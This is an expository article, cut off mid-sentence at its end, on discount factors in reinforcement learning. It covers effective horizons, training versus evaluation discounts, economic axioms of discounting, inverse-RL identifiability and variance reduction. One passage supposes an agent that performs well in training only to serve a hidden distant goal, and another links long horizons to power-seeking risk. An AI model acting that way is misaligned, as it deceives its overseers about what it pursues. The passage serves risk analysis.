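# Discount factors in reinforcement learning practice and discounting as an agent's preference

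## What a discount factor is and three things it is taken to describe

In reinforcement learning, a discount factor, usually written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay before the reward arrives. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives one step later, 8.1 after two steps, and about 1.2 after twenty. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) traces the discount factor to a model of discounted utility that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937.

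Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which the learning algorithm adjusts to collect more reward. Some tasks are divided into episodes, such as games of chess, and the environment resets after each one. Others are continuing tasks, such as regulating a building's temperature, which go on indefinitely without a reset.

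### Return, value and horizon

The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards that follow it. The discounted return is the same sum with each reward shrunk according to its delay:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, says that γ keeps the sum finite when the task never ends and puts more weight on rewards that come sooner.

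In a continuing task, discounting keeps the return finite so that policies can be compared. A policy that earns 1 per step forever and one that earns 2 per step forever both have an infinite undiscounted return, but with γ below 1, the first has a return of 1/(1−γ) and the second has twice that. (Researchers can also compare policies by their average reward per step, without discounting.) Discounting also gives the agent a reason to finish sooner, because earlier rewards count more. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of a task counts as 0.86 if the agent gets there in 15 steps and as 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent myopic. When a task is sure to end, the sum is finite without discounting and γ can be 1, though practitioners often discount in episodic tasks too, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep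 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

Rewards usually depend partly on chance, so algorithms work with expected returns. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy from then on. It obeys a one-step recursion, because everything after the first reward in the formula above is just γ times the return from the next step:

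Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

The value of a state is therefore the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Many algorithms learn by applying this rule repeatedly, using the estimate for the next state to correct the estimate for the current one. One mathematical reason to keep γ below 1, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that it makes the update a contraction, meaning that each full pass over the states reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. If the largest error is 100 points, it is at most 90 after one pass with γ = 0.9 and at most 99 with γ = 0.99.

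γ can be expressed as a length of time in two ways. The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted return of 1/(1−γ), the same as that many undiscounted rewards, so the effective horizon measures roughly how far ahead rewards still matter to the return. The half-life is ln(0.5)/ln(γ) steps, the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* calls the half-life the "effective horizon" and defines it as the delay beyond which only half of the total weight remains. Under ordinary discounting, the two definitions of the half-life agree.

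Neither figure is a cutoff. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, but a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and a large enough reward well beyond the horizon can outweigh nearer ones.

Both figures are also measured in steps, which can last any length of time. In Murphy's example, a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds with γ = 0.95 has an effective horizon of 20 steps, or 2 seconds. OpenAI quoted half-lives in clock time for OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game Dota 2. Because small changes in γ near 1 change the horizon a lot, raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 in one training run lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes.

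The same formula also describes a task that stops with probability 1−γ after every step. The chance that the task is still running after k steps is γ^k, so the expected sum of an agent's undiscounted rewards equals the discounted return. The agent can expect to collect 1/(1−γ) rewards before the task ends. Murphy treats this stopping risk as the general meaning of the discount factor. It seems safer to call it an equivalence, because γ is compatible with both impatience and a risk that the task stops, and which of them the designers had in mind, if either, cannot be determined from the formula alone.

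### A reward of 1 now or 3 in 50 steps

An agent at a fork must choose between two paths. The left path gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the right path gives a reward of 3 after 50 steps. There are no other rewards, and the episode ends after the fiftieth step on either path.

The left path has a discounted return of 1 and the right path has a discounted return of 3γ^50. The right path's return is larger only if γ exceeds the fiftieth root of one third, about 0.978. An agent that maximizes discounted return therefore goes left when γ = 0.97, since the right path's return is about 0.65, and goes right when γ = 0.99, since that return is about 1.82.

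The recursion multiplies the value by γ at each step back from the reward. With γ = 0.97, the state in which the agent collects the 3 is worth 3, the state one step before it is worth 2.91, and the state before that is worth 2.82. The value drops below 1 at the thirty-seventh step back, so this agent would wait up to 36 steps for the 3.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Present worth of 3 in 50 steps | Longest wait at which 3 beats 1 now (steps) |
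|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 22.8 | 0.65 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69.0 | 1.82 | 109 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 692.8 | 2.85 | 1,098 |

How long the agent will wait depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as on γ. If the reward on the right path were 5, the agent with γ = 0.97 would go right, because 5 × 0.97^50 is about 1.09, even though the reward lies well past its effective horizon of 33 steps.

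### Three meanings of "the agent's discount factor"

Someone who says an agent has a discount factor of 0.97 may be talking about how its designers score it, how they trained it, or what it is now trying to achieve.

The evaluation discount is the γ with which the designers score the finished agent. It expresses what they want from the task, and it is often 1. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives the example of the Arcade Learning Environment, a benchmark of Atari 2600 games. Most of the algorithms tested there use a γ below 1, but researchers publish undiscounted total scores per episode, up to a maximum number of steps, so the published score is a different objective from the one most of the agents optimize. Castro thinks this may even be desirable, as a kind of test condition, but wants papers to state both discounts, which he labels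 γ_train and γ_eval.

The training discount is the γ used in the learning algorithm. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, call it the guidance discount factor and study what happens when it is lower than the evaluation discount, which is 0.99 in their small grid-world experiments. According to the thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), γ should ideally come from the task, but with deep neural networks a lower γ generally makes performance much more stable, even where the objective contains no discounting. The thesis acknowledges that this practice blurs the meaning of γ, because a characteristic of the problem becomes a setting that engineers can adjust or let the system learn.

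At the fork, the two discounts can favor different branches. Suppose the designers want the largest undiscounted total reward, so their evaluation discount is 1. Suppose also that training works perfectly, so the agent learns the best policy for whatever γ the algorithm used.

| Training discount | Path taken | Return at γ = 0.97 | Return at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Left | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | Right | 0.65 | 3 |

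The agent trained with 0.97 misses two thirds of the available reward by the designers' standard, but it has made no mistake under its own training objective. Castro argues more generally that optimality is relative to γ. If the same algorithm runs with two discount factors, it is unclear which resulting policy is better until someone chooses a γ for the comparison. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) reflects this in its notation, with separate labels for the γ used to produce a policy and the γ used to evaluate it.

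However, a gap between the two discount factors doesn't always change what the agent does. If the right path gave its reward of 3 after only 10 steps, it would be worth about 2.21 at γ = 0.97. The agent would then go right under either training discount, so the designers would lose nothing by training with the lower one.

A trained agent acts to bring about certain consequences, and its motivational horizon is how far in the future those consequences lie. Developers do not set this horizon directly. A trained policy maps observations to actions, and γ need not appear in that mapping. γ is more closely linked to the horizon in agents that choose actions by comparing learned values, because those values estimate discounted returns. Even in these agents, behavior in unfamiliar situations depends on how the estimates generalize.

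The fork shows how an agent's motivational horizon could differ from its training discount. Three agents trained with γ = 0.97 could all go left for different reasons. The first compares discounted sums. It would go right if the wait for the 3 fell to 36 steps, and it has a discount factor in the economist's sense, a stable preference that its choices reveal. The second has only acquired a habit of turning left. It would still turn left if the two rewards were swapped, and it has no real motivational horizon. The third is pursuing something 500 steps away, long after the episode ends, and takes the 1 because doing well in training serves that goal. All three collect the same rewards at the same steps in training, so their returns are identical whatever γ the algorithm uses. Telling them apart takes evidence beyond that one choice, such as how they behave when the delays or rewards change.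 How often training produces any of these agents is an empirical question that the definitions leave open.

Ordinary descriptions of γ ignore these differences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, says that with γ close to one "the agent values future rewards more strongly." This is correct as a description of the objective in the formula, but the claim that it also describes what a trained system cares about needs separate support.

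The distinction between a training discount and a motivational horizon matters for judging risk. Money, computing power and influence tend to bring their benefits late, so an agent that truly discounts steeply gains little from acquiring them. At γ = 0.97 per step, such an agent would value a benefit 500 steps away at less than a millionth of the same benefit now, and would give up almost nothing today to secure it. The γ in an AI system's published settings is a training discount, so a low value is reassuring about long-term power-seeking only if the system's motivational horizon is also short.

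## Discounting as a preference: the axioms and what choices can reveal

Economists use a discount factor γ to describe what someone values, treating it as a rate of exchange between value now and value later. An agent with γ = 0.97 per step is indifferent between 97 units of value now and 100 units one step later, and it accepts the same rate between any two consecutive steps.

### Samuelson's model and Koopmans's axioms

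Samuelson arrived at discounted utility while working on a different problem. As Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, explains, he wanted to measure how much satisfaction a person gets from income, on a scale where differences in satisfaction have a meaning. He imagined someone who receives a sum of money and decides how to spread the spending over a period. He assumed that this person maximizes the total satisfaction from all moments, with later satisfaction shrunk at a constant rate. The pattern of spending then reveals the shape of the utility function, which gives the satisfaction from each level of spending. Samuelson worked in continuous time, but in discrete steps the total is

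u(x₀) + γu(x₁) + γ²u(x₂) + …

where xₜ is spending at step t and u is the utility function. This is the discounted return from reinforcement learning with utility in place of reward.

Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize such a total. One difficulty is that the formula makes satisfaction at each moment depend only on consumption at that moment. It cannot represent Fievet's example of a dinner at which the value of the first dish depends on whether there will be a second. One advantage of a constant discount rate, which Samuelson also noticed, is that someone who makes a new plan at every moment, always discounting from the present, will keep choosing what the original plan recommended.

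*Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) starts instead from simple conditions on preferences over consumption programs, which are infinite sequences stating what a person consumes at each step. The most important is stationarity. If two programs have the same first step, deleting that step from both and moving everything else one step earlier doesn't change how the person ranks them. Someone who would rather have $1,000 in five years than $1,100 in six, with nothing else different, must therefore prefer $1,000 today to $1,100 in a year.

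To see why this leads to a constant γ, suppose the person ranks programs by a weighted sum, with weights d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on. When two programs share their first step, only the weights d₁, d₂, d₃, … affect the comparison. Deleting that step gives the remaining consumption the weights d₀, d₁, d₂, …. The two comparisons can agree for every pair of programs only if the first list of weights is a fixed multiple of the second. Calling the multiple γ and setting d₀ to 1 gives d₁ = γ, d₂ = γ², and so on.

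The weighted sum needs another axiom, which Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, call initial-tradeoff independence. It requires that trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what the person consumes later. They prove that these two axioms, together with some technical conditions, hold exactly when the person maximizes discounted utility with a γ strictly between 0 and 1. One of the technical conditions is that a sufficiently remote future has little effect on preferences. Koopmans derived impatience from his postulates, at least for broad classes of programs, rather than assuming it separately.

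These results establish what preferences a person with a constant discount factor must have, but not whether anyone has them. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe stationarity as the most critical empirical condition in the model, and say that observed violations of it led economists to develop other discount functions.

### What the reinforcement learning versions add

Koopmans's programs involve no chance and no actions. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, extends the approach to agents that act in uncertain environments. He points out that nobody had shown that a fixed γ suits general use, for example as a model of human preferences. His agent ranks "prospects", each a starting state paired with a policy to follow from there.

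Four of his seven axioms are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard ones for rational choice among gambles. A fifth requires the agent to be indifferent between two policies that lead to identical behavior from its starting state. A sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans the same way just before and just after it takes an action. The last, horizon continuity, ensures that what happens after the first n steps matters less and less as n grows.

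From these axioms Pitis derives a recursion like the one for value functions:

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected U of the next state)

Here U(s, a) is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The discount Γ can vary with the state and the action. Dynamic consistency preserves the order of the agent's preferences across a step, but the differences in utility between options can shrink by 10% after one action and by 1% after another. Γ can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

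Pitis illustrates the problem with a fixed γ using an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, staying on the high path 50, and staying on the middle path 0. He also assigns values to plans that start on a higher path and later move down. He then sets γ = 0.9 and looks for rewards that reproduce the value of the best behavior. Those rewards make staying on the high path worth −30 and staying on the middle path worth −20, which reverses the agent's ranking of the two. The same reversal occurs for every fixed γ below 1, although the original preferences satisfy all seven axioms.

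In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) examine the computer scientist Richard Sutton's hypothesis that all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles over histories. They add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference, to the four standard ones. Suppose an agent prefers history A to history B by 10 units, and we put the same event t before both. The axiom requires the agent to prefer "t, then A" to "t, then B" by γ(t) times 10 units, which is 9 units if γ(t) = 0.9.

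They prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if some choice of reward and discount for each transition reproduces it. The discount can again vary, but here it must lie between 0 and 1. The preferences determine γ, and therefore whether the right objective is a discounted sum, an undiscounted total or an average.

Some goals violate the axioms, such as maximizing one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit. Penalizing variation in the return also violates them, although adding information to the state can fix this. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasizes that a reward function also cannot encode goals whose values are incomparable or incommensurable.

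Bowling and colleagues apply their theorem both to an agent's own preferences and to those of a designer who wants the agent to pursue a goal. In the second case, γ describes the designer's preferences, so it is closer to an evaluation discount than to a property of the trained agent. The theorem does not guarantee that training will give the agent the same preferences.

### Building an agent with a chosen time preference

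Engineers can also choose the discount function to give an agent a particular attitude to time. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) take this approach in *Decoupling Time and Risk*. Their method accepts any discount function that never rises with delay, and engineers set the agent's attitude to risk separately.

A major alternative to constant discounting is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after t steps has weight 1/(1 + kt). Suppose k = 1 and the agent can have $1 at step t or $1.10 at step t + 1. If t = 0, it takes the $1, because the later payment is worth $0.55 to it. If t = 365, it prefers to wait for the $1.10. An agent with a constant γ would make the same choice in both cases, waiting if γ is above about 0.909 and taking the $1 if γ is below that.

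In a small grid world, Moghimi and colleagues compare six exits at increasing distances, most of which pay one of two equally likely amounts. With γ = 0.8, the best exit for a strongly risk-averse agent has a guaranteed payment of 20. Under hyperbolic discounting, the best exit for the same agent is a more distant one that pays 30 or 40. For a risk-neutral agent, switching to hyperbolic discounting instead makes a nearer exit best. So an observer who sees an agent choose a distant reward cannot attribute the choice to patience without knowing how the agent treats risk.

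They also simulate an investor who can pay for an early goal, a later one, or both. When the later goal is worth twice as much, a risk-neutral investor with hyperbolic discounting is substantially more likely to pay for the early goal than one with exponential discounting. Strong risk aversion reduces this difference, because the investor then secures a goal as soon as possible under either kind of discounting.

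A hyperbolic agent that measures delay from the current step will abandon its own plans. Moghimi and colleagues find this flaw in the method of *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. Their agent keeps track of the time and follows the plan that was best at the start. It outscored a version using the inconsistent method in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a mean improvement of about 40% and a median of about 18%. The evidence is limited to three training runs per game, and because both versions used hyperbolic discounting, it supports consistent planning rather than hyperbolic over exponential discounting.

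The work shows that engineers can specify a time preference and design an algorithm to optimize for it. It does not test whether an agent trained in the usual way comes to prefer sooner rewards as strongly as its training discount implies.

### Why choices leave the discount factor open

Suppose an observer who sees only an agent's choices offers it a small reward now or a large reward later, varying the delay. One agent values the large reward 3 times as much as the small one and has γ = 0.97. Another values it 1.437 times as much and has γ = 0.99. Both will wait up to 36 steps for the large reward but no longer, so these offers can't distinguish them.

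The numbers match because raising 0.97 and 3 to the power of about 0.33 gives 0.99 and 1.437. Raising every value and the discount factor to the same power leaves all choices between single dated rewards unchanged. Fievet discusses a 1982 theorem by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein to this effect, and concludes that the discount rate alone cannot measure preference for the present.

Choices between bundles of rewards can distinguish the two agents. Offered either one large reward now or two small rewards, one now and one a step later, the first agent takes the large reward because 3 is more than 1.97. The second takes the two small ones because 1.99 is more than 1.437. Bleichrodt and colleagues can prove that γ is unique because their theorem assumes that we know the person's ranking of whole programs, including bundles like these.

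An observer of a reinforcement learning agent usually has much less information, often just its behavior in one environment. Pitis proves that if a policy is optimal for preferences satisfying his axioms, then for every γ in [0, 1) there is a reward function that makes the same policy optimal. For example, suppose an agent can take a reward of 2 and finish, or wait one step and collect 3. With γ = 0.9 it waits, because the delayed reward is worth 2.7. The following rewards produce the same choice with other discount factors.

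| γ | Reward for taking | Reward for waiting | Reward for collecting | Total value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.7 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 2 | −0.27 | 3 | 2.7 |

The agent in the first row likes waiting and doesn't care about the future, while the agent in the last row dislikes waiting but cares a lot about what comes next. Occasional mistakes would not help the observer tell the agents apart if the mistake rate depends only on the actions' values, because those values are the same in every row.

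Changing the environment would help tell the two agents apart. If collecting the 3 took four steps of waiting, the agent with γ = 0.9 would take the 2, since 3 × 0.9⁴ is about 1.97. The agent with γ = 0 would keep waiting if each step of waiting still gave it 2.7. But the observer would need to know how the agent's rewards carry over to the new environment, which is part of what the observer is trying to find out.

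### What goes wrong when the assumed discount is mistaken

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Different combinations of reward function and discount factor can explain the same behavior, so most methods assume a discount factor and then solve for the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how far such inferences can be trusted. They note that the ambiguity matters a great deal to someone who wants to understand the agent's motives, though it may not matter if the goal is only to imitate the agent.

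Even with the correct γ, behavior identifies the reward only up to a "potential", a standard result presented in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). A potential Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. Adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step leaves the agent's best choices the same, because the discounted additions cancel over a whole path except for a term fixed by the starting state (provided Φ is zero wherever the task ends). Engineers sometimes add such terms deliberately, as a form of reward shaping.

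A mistaken γ is worse because the additions no longer cancel. If the true discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.91, the inferred reward can be off by 0.01 × Φ(next state). Behavior places no limit on Φ, and if Φ(next state) is 1,000, the error is 10, which is more than any reward in the waiting example.

Skalse and Abate prove general versions of this result. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that if a method cannot detect potentials and assumes the wrong γ, the reward it infers may lead to the wrong optimal policies in any environment where actions have non-trivial effects on the state. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that even when the assumed γ is very close to the true one, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be close to the true reward. By contrast, one of the standard models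 of noisy choice tolerates any mistake about how noisy the agent is.

These are worst-case results, and a method that restricts the possible rewards might do better. But the waiting example shows how an ordinary error could mislead. An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 infers a reward of 1.2 for waiting and predicts the original choice correctly, but then predicts that the agent will wait for the 3 however long it takes, when it gives up at four steps.

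Assuming a constant γ may be a mistake. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider agents that discount hyperbolically or in other non-exponential ways. They find that inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough about the reward to identify the agent's correct optimal policy.

The right kind of additional data can reduce the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, in a class of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, observing two agents with the same reward and different discount rates identifies that reward up to a constant. The observer must know the discount rates and that the agents share a reward, but can't assume either about an unfamiliar AI system.

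### When an agent really has a discount factor

"This agent has a discount factor of 0.97" can be a true statement about preferences only if the agent's choices across many situations fit a single ranking of outcomes, including gambles and sequences. The ranking also has to be stationary, so that the agent discounts each step at the same rate whatever the date, state or action. If the rate varies, the agent may still be rational by Pitis's axioms, but no single number describes how it discounts the future.

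The statement also needs a length for each step and an account of what the agent values. An observer can establish those values from the agent's choices between bundles or from other evidence about its goals, but its willingness to wait is not enough. This limits how much we can learn from experiments that ask language models to choose between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later.

None of these conditions involves the training discount. At the fork, the agent that compares discounted sums satisfies them with γ = 0.97, while the agent that only has a habit of turning left does not satisfy them. The agent with the distant goal might also have a discount factor, but it would probably be much closer to 1 and would apply to a goal that the training rewards never measured.

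## Why a lower discount factor can improve learning

Designers who score an agent on its total reward usually still train it with γ below 1, because a learning algorithm has to estimate returns from a limited number of noisy trials, and those estimates get less reliable as γ approaches 1. With a lower γ, the algorithm estimates a slightly different quantity from the one the designers care about, but estimates it more accurately, so the agent can end up with more total reward.

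### Noise, bias and credit

Suppose the reward at every step includes random noise with variance σ², independent of the noise at other steps. Discounting multiplies the noise k steps ahead by γ^k, which multiplies its variance by γ^2k. The variance of the whole return is therefore

σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1−γ²)

This variance is about 5σ² for γ = 0.9, 50σ² for γ = 0.99 and 500σ² for γ = 0.999. Averaging over n trials divides the variance by n, so with γ = 0.999 the algorithm needs about 95 times as many trials as with γ = 0.9 to estimate the return equally precisely. Correlated noise makes the problem worse. If the noise were identical at every step of a trial, perhaps because a simulated robot starts some trials on slippery ground, the variance would be σ²/(1−γ)², or 100σ², 10,000σ² and 1,000,000σ² for the same three discount factors.

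Much of this noise is unrelated to the action the algorithm is evaluating. Working out which rewards an action caused is called the credit assignment problem. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) analyzes this problem with a response function, which gives the amount by which an action changes the expected reward at each later step, compared with the policy's usual behavior. The action's advantage is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by γ once per step of delay.

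For example, suppose an action raises the reward by 1 now and at each of the next four steps, then has no effect. Suppose also that the noise is independent, with σ² = 1. The last column of the table compares how many trials the algorithm needs to detect the action's effect with the same reliability.

| γ | Variance of the return | Advantage of the action | Trials needed, relative to γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
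| 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 4.90 | 6.7 |
| 0.999 | 500.3 | 4.99 | 64 |

When an action's effects all arrive within a few steps, raising γ hardly changes the action's advantage. It mostly adds noise to the advantage estimate from rewards that the action did not influence. A lower γ gives most of those rewards little weight in the estimate.

Suppose the same action also leads to a reward of −10 after 200 steps, so its total effect is −5. Its advantage is still 4.10 with γ = 0.9, 3.56 with γ = 0.99, and −3.20 with γ = 0.999. With either of the lower discount factors, the algorithm will learn to take the action, and more data will not correct this error because it is a bias introduced by the lower γ. As Schulman and colleagues point out, the bias is small if an action's effect on rewards has faded after about 1/(1−γ) steps, so the best γ depends on the task.

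### Generalized advantage estimation

Schulman and colleagues developed a widely used way of estimating advantages in policy gradient methods. These methods adjust a policy's parameters directly by following the gradient of an objective, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases the objective fastest. For each action the agent took, the methods compute the parameter change that would make the action more probable and multiply it by an estimate of the action's advantage. Actions that turned out better than average therefore become more likely, and actions that turned out worse become less likely.

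The estimate usually relies on a critic, which is a learned value function V. After one step, the algorithm can compare what happened with what the critic predicted:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the critic values the current state at 10, and the agent receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state valued at 12, then with γ = 0.9 the one-step error δₜ is 1 + 0.9 × 12 − 10 = 1.8, so the step went 1.8 better than the critic predicted. If the critic were perfect, the average δₜ for an action would equal the action's advantage. δₜ has little noise, but errors in the critic can make it systematically wrong.

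To depend less on the critic, the algorithm can use more of the rewards that the agent actually received. Adding the next error gives a two-step estimate, in which the critic's value for the middle state cancels:

δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²V(sₜ₊₂) − V(sₜ)

Longer sums work in the same way. They contain more noise, but any error in the critic's final prediction matters less because γ shrinks it. Generalized advantage estimation averages the estimates of every length, giving the one-step estimate a weight of 1−λ, the two-step estimate (1−λ)λ, the three-step estimate (1−λ)λ², and so on. Here λ is a second number between 0 and 1. The error δₜ₊ₗ appears only in estimates longer than l steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to λ^l. The average is therefore

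Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The formula keeps only the one-step error when λ = 0, and when λ = 1 it adds up all the discounted rewards the agent received and subtracts the critic's initial prediction.

γ and λ appear as a product but have different effects. γ also appears inside each δ and determines what the critic predicts, so a γ below 1 biases the result even if the critic is perfect, whereas a λ below 1 does so only if the critic is wrong. For example, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weights on the errors have an effective horizon of about 17 steps, but the critic still predicts returns with an effective horizon of 100 steps. If an action raises the expected reward 80 steps later, a good critic's prediction rises immediately, so the action gets credit through δₜ. Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ, and suggest this is because λ introduces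 far less bias when the critic is reasonably accurate.

"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" defines the goal as maximizing total undiscounted reward and introduces γ as a parameter that reduces variance at the cost of bias. The paper treats bias as the more serious problem, because an algorithm can overcome variance with more samples but may settle on a poor policy if its estimates are biased.

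The experiments varied both γ and λ. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 steps, the best results after 20 rounds of training, averaged over 21 runs, came from γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, the best γ was between 0.99 and 0.995. The robot acted every 0.01 seconds, so its effective horizon was one to two seconds, while an episode could last 20 seconds. It still learned a fast and stable gait. A short horizon probably does little harm in this task because a robot that always avoids falling in the next two seconds stays up for the whole episode.

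### Planning with a model learned from little data

The same trade-off arises in model-based reinforcement learning, where the algorithm estimates a model of the environment from data and then computes the best policy for that model. Lowering γ shortens the planning horizon, which saves computation but cannot improve the policy if the model is exact. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that when the model is estimated from data, a policy computed with a lower γ can do better in the real environment than one computed with the γ that the task specifies.

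They measure the planning loss, which is the expected return under the evaluation discount that the agent gives up in the real environment by following the policy that is optimal in the estimated model under the planning discount. Their upper bound on this loss is the sum of two terms.

One term bounds the loss from planning with the wrong discount, and it grows as the planning discount falls. If rewards lie between 0 and R, lowering the discount from γₑ to γ reduces a policy's return by at most R/(1−γₑ) − R/(1−γ). This limits how badly the lower discount can misrank policies. With γₑ = 0.99, the limit is 0 for γ = 0.99, 50R for γ = 0.98 and 90R for γ = 0.9.

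The other term, which covers errors in the estimated model, shrinks as the planning discount falls or the amount of data grows. Jiang and colleagues explain the discount's effect by treating the planning horizon as a control on complexity, like the number of terms in a curve fitted to data. At γ = 0, the planner considers only immediate rewards, so errors in the estimated transitions between states cannot mislead it. As γ rises, more policies become optimal for some possible estimate of the transitions, so the planner has more opportunities to choose a policy that looks good only because of chance patterns in the data.

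A small example shows both effects. An agent can take a sure reward of 1 or choose one of ten gambles. Each gamble has a 10% chance of paying 6 after ten steps and otherwise pays nothing, so it is worth 0.6 on average and the agent should take the 1. The agent doesn't know the odds and estimates each gamble's value from five tries. With γ = 1, a single success in five tries makes a gamble look worth 1.2. There is a 99.5% chance that at least one gamble looks better than the sure reward, so the agent almost always chooses badly. With γ = 0.9, a payment ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value, and a gamble looks better than the sure reward only after at least three successes in five tries. The chance of a bad choice falls to about 8%.

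With 1,000 tries of each gamble, the agent would almost never make this mistake with γ = 1, so a lower discount factor would not help. It could also lead the agent to choose worse. If the true chance of a payment were 30%, each gamble would be worth 1.8, but an agent with γ = 0.9 would value it at about 0.63 and take the 1 instead, however much data it had.

Experiments by Jiang and colleagues confirmed that a lower planning discount can improve performance in the true environment. *POMRL* (2022) reports simulations in which the planning loss fell and the best planning discount rose as the number of samples increased. More accurate prior knowledge about the transitions had the same effect. These results are hard to reconcile with treating the best planning discount as a property of the task or of anyone's preferences, because neither changes when the planner collects more data.

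### A lower discount factor as a penalty on large values

Amit and colleagues found an exact description of what a lower γ does to some methods for learning a value function. The simplest of these adjusts the estimate V(s) after each step from a state s to a next state s′, in proportion to the one-step error:

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Let γₑ be the evaluation discount, which is higher than γ. Multiplying the error by γₑ/γ and rearranging gives

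(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ−γ)/γ)V(s)

The first three terms are the ordinary one-step error for the higher discount γₑ, with slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls the estimate toward zero. Adding a penalty of cV(s)², with c = (γₑ−γ)/(2γ), to the loss the algorithm minimizes would produce the same pull. To make up for the multiplication, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, has to shrink to γ/γₑ of its original value.

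With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, for example, the rewards are multiplied by 1.1, the learning rate is divided by 1.1, and c is 0.05. An algorithm using γ = 0.9 and one using γ = 0.99 with these changes produce identical estimates at every step if they start from the same parameters and see the same data. Engineers could therefore have used either discount factor to learn the same value function. The proof covers several standard methods of learning values, but not every algorithm that uses a discount factor.

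Such penalties are a common form of regularization, which discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. The penalty equivalent to a lower γ applies to each state in proportion to how often that state appears in the data, so rarely visited states, where the estimates are least reliable, get the least regularization. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower γ to help less when the data cover the states unevenly.

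Tests in 1,000 randomly generated four-by-four grid worlds showed the expected pattern. A lower γ also helped more when there was less data and when the environment mixed slowly, meaning that the agent's starting point still affected which states it visited long afterward. A short run of data represents such an environment poorly. Leaving γ at 0.99 and penalizing large parameters worked about as well as lowering γ.

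Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots with TD3, an algorithm that learns a policy and a critic together. They trained each agent for at most 200,000 steps, scored it by its average undiscounted return over 1,000 new episodes, and repeated each experiment 20 times. With 200,000 steps, the best γ was around 0.99, and with fewer steps a lower γ was generally better. They also tested the ordinary parameter penalty with γ fixed at 0.999, and it worked better than a lower γ in some cases and worse in others. The results varied a lot between robots, so Amit and colleagues recommend searching for the best γ separately for each task and amount of data.

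### The missing weight in the policy gradient

So far, the argument has taken for granted that an algorithm with a discount factor of γ tries to maximize the discounted return. Most policy gradient methods do something else. The true gradient of the discounted return from the start of an episode is

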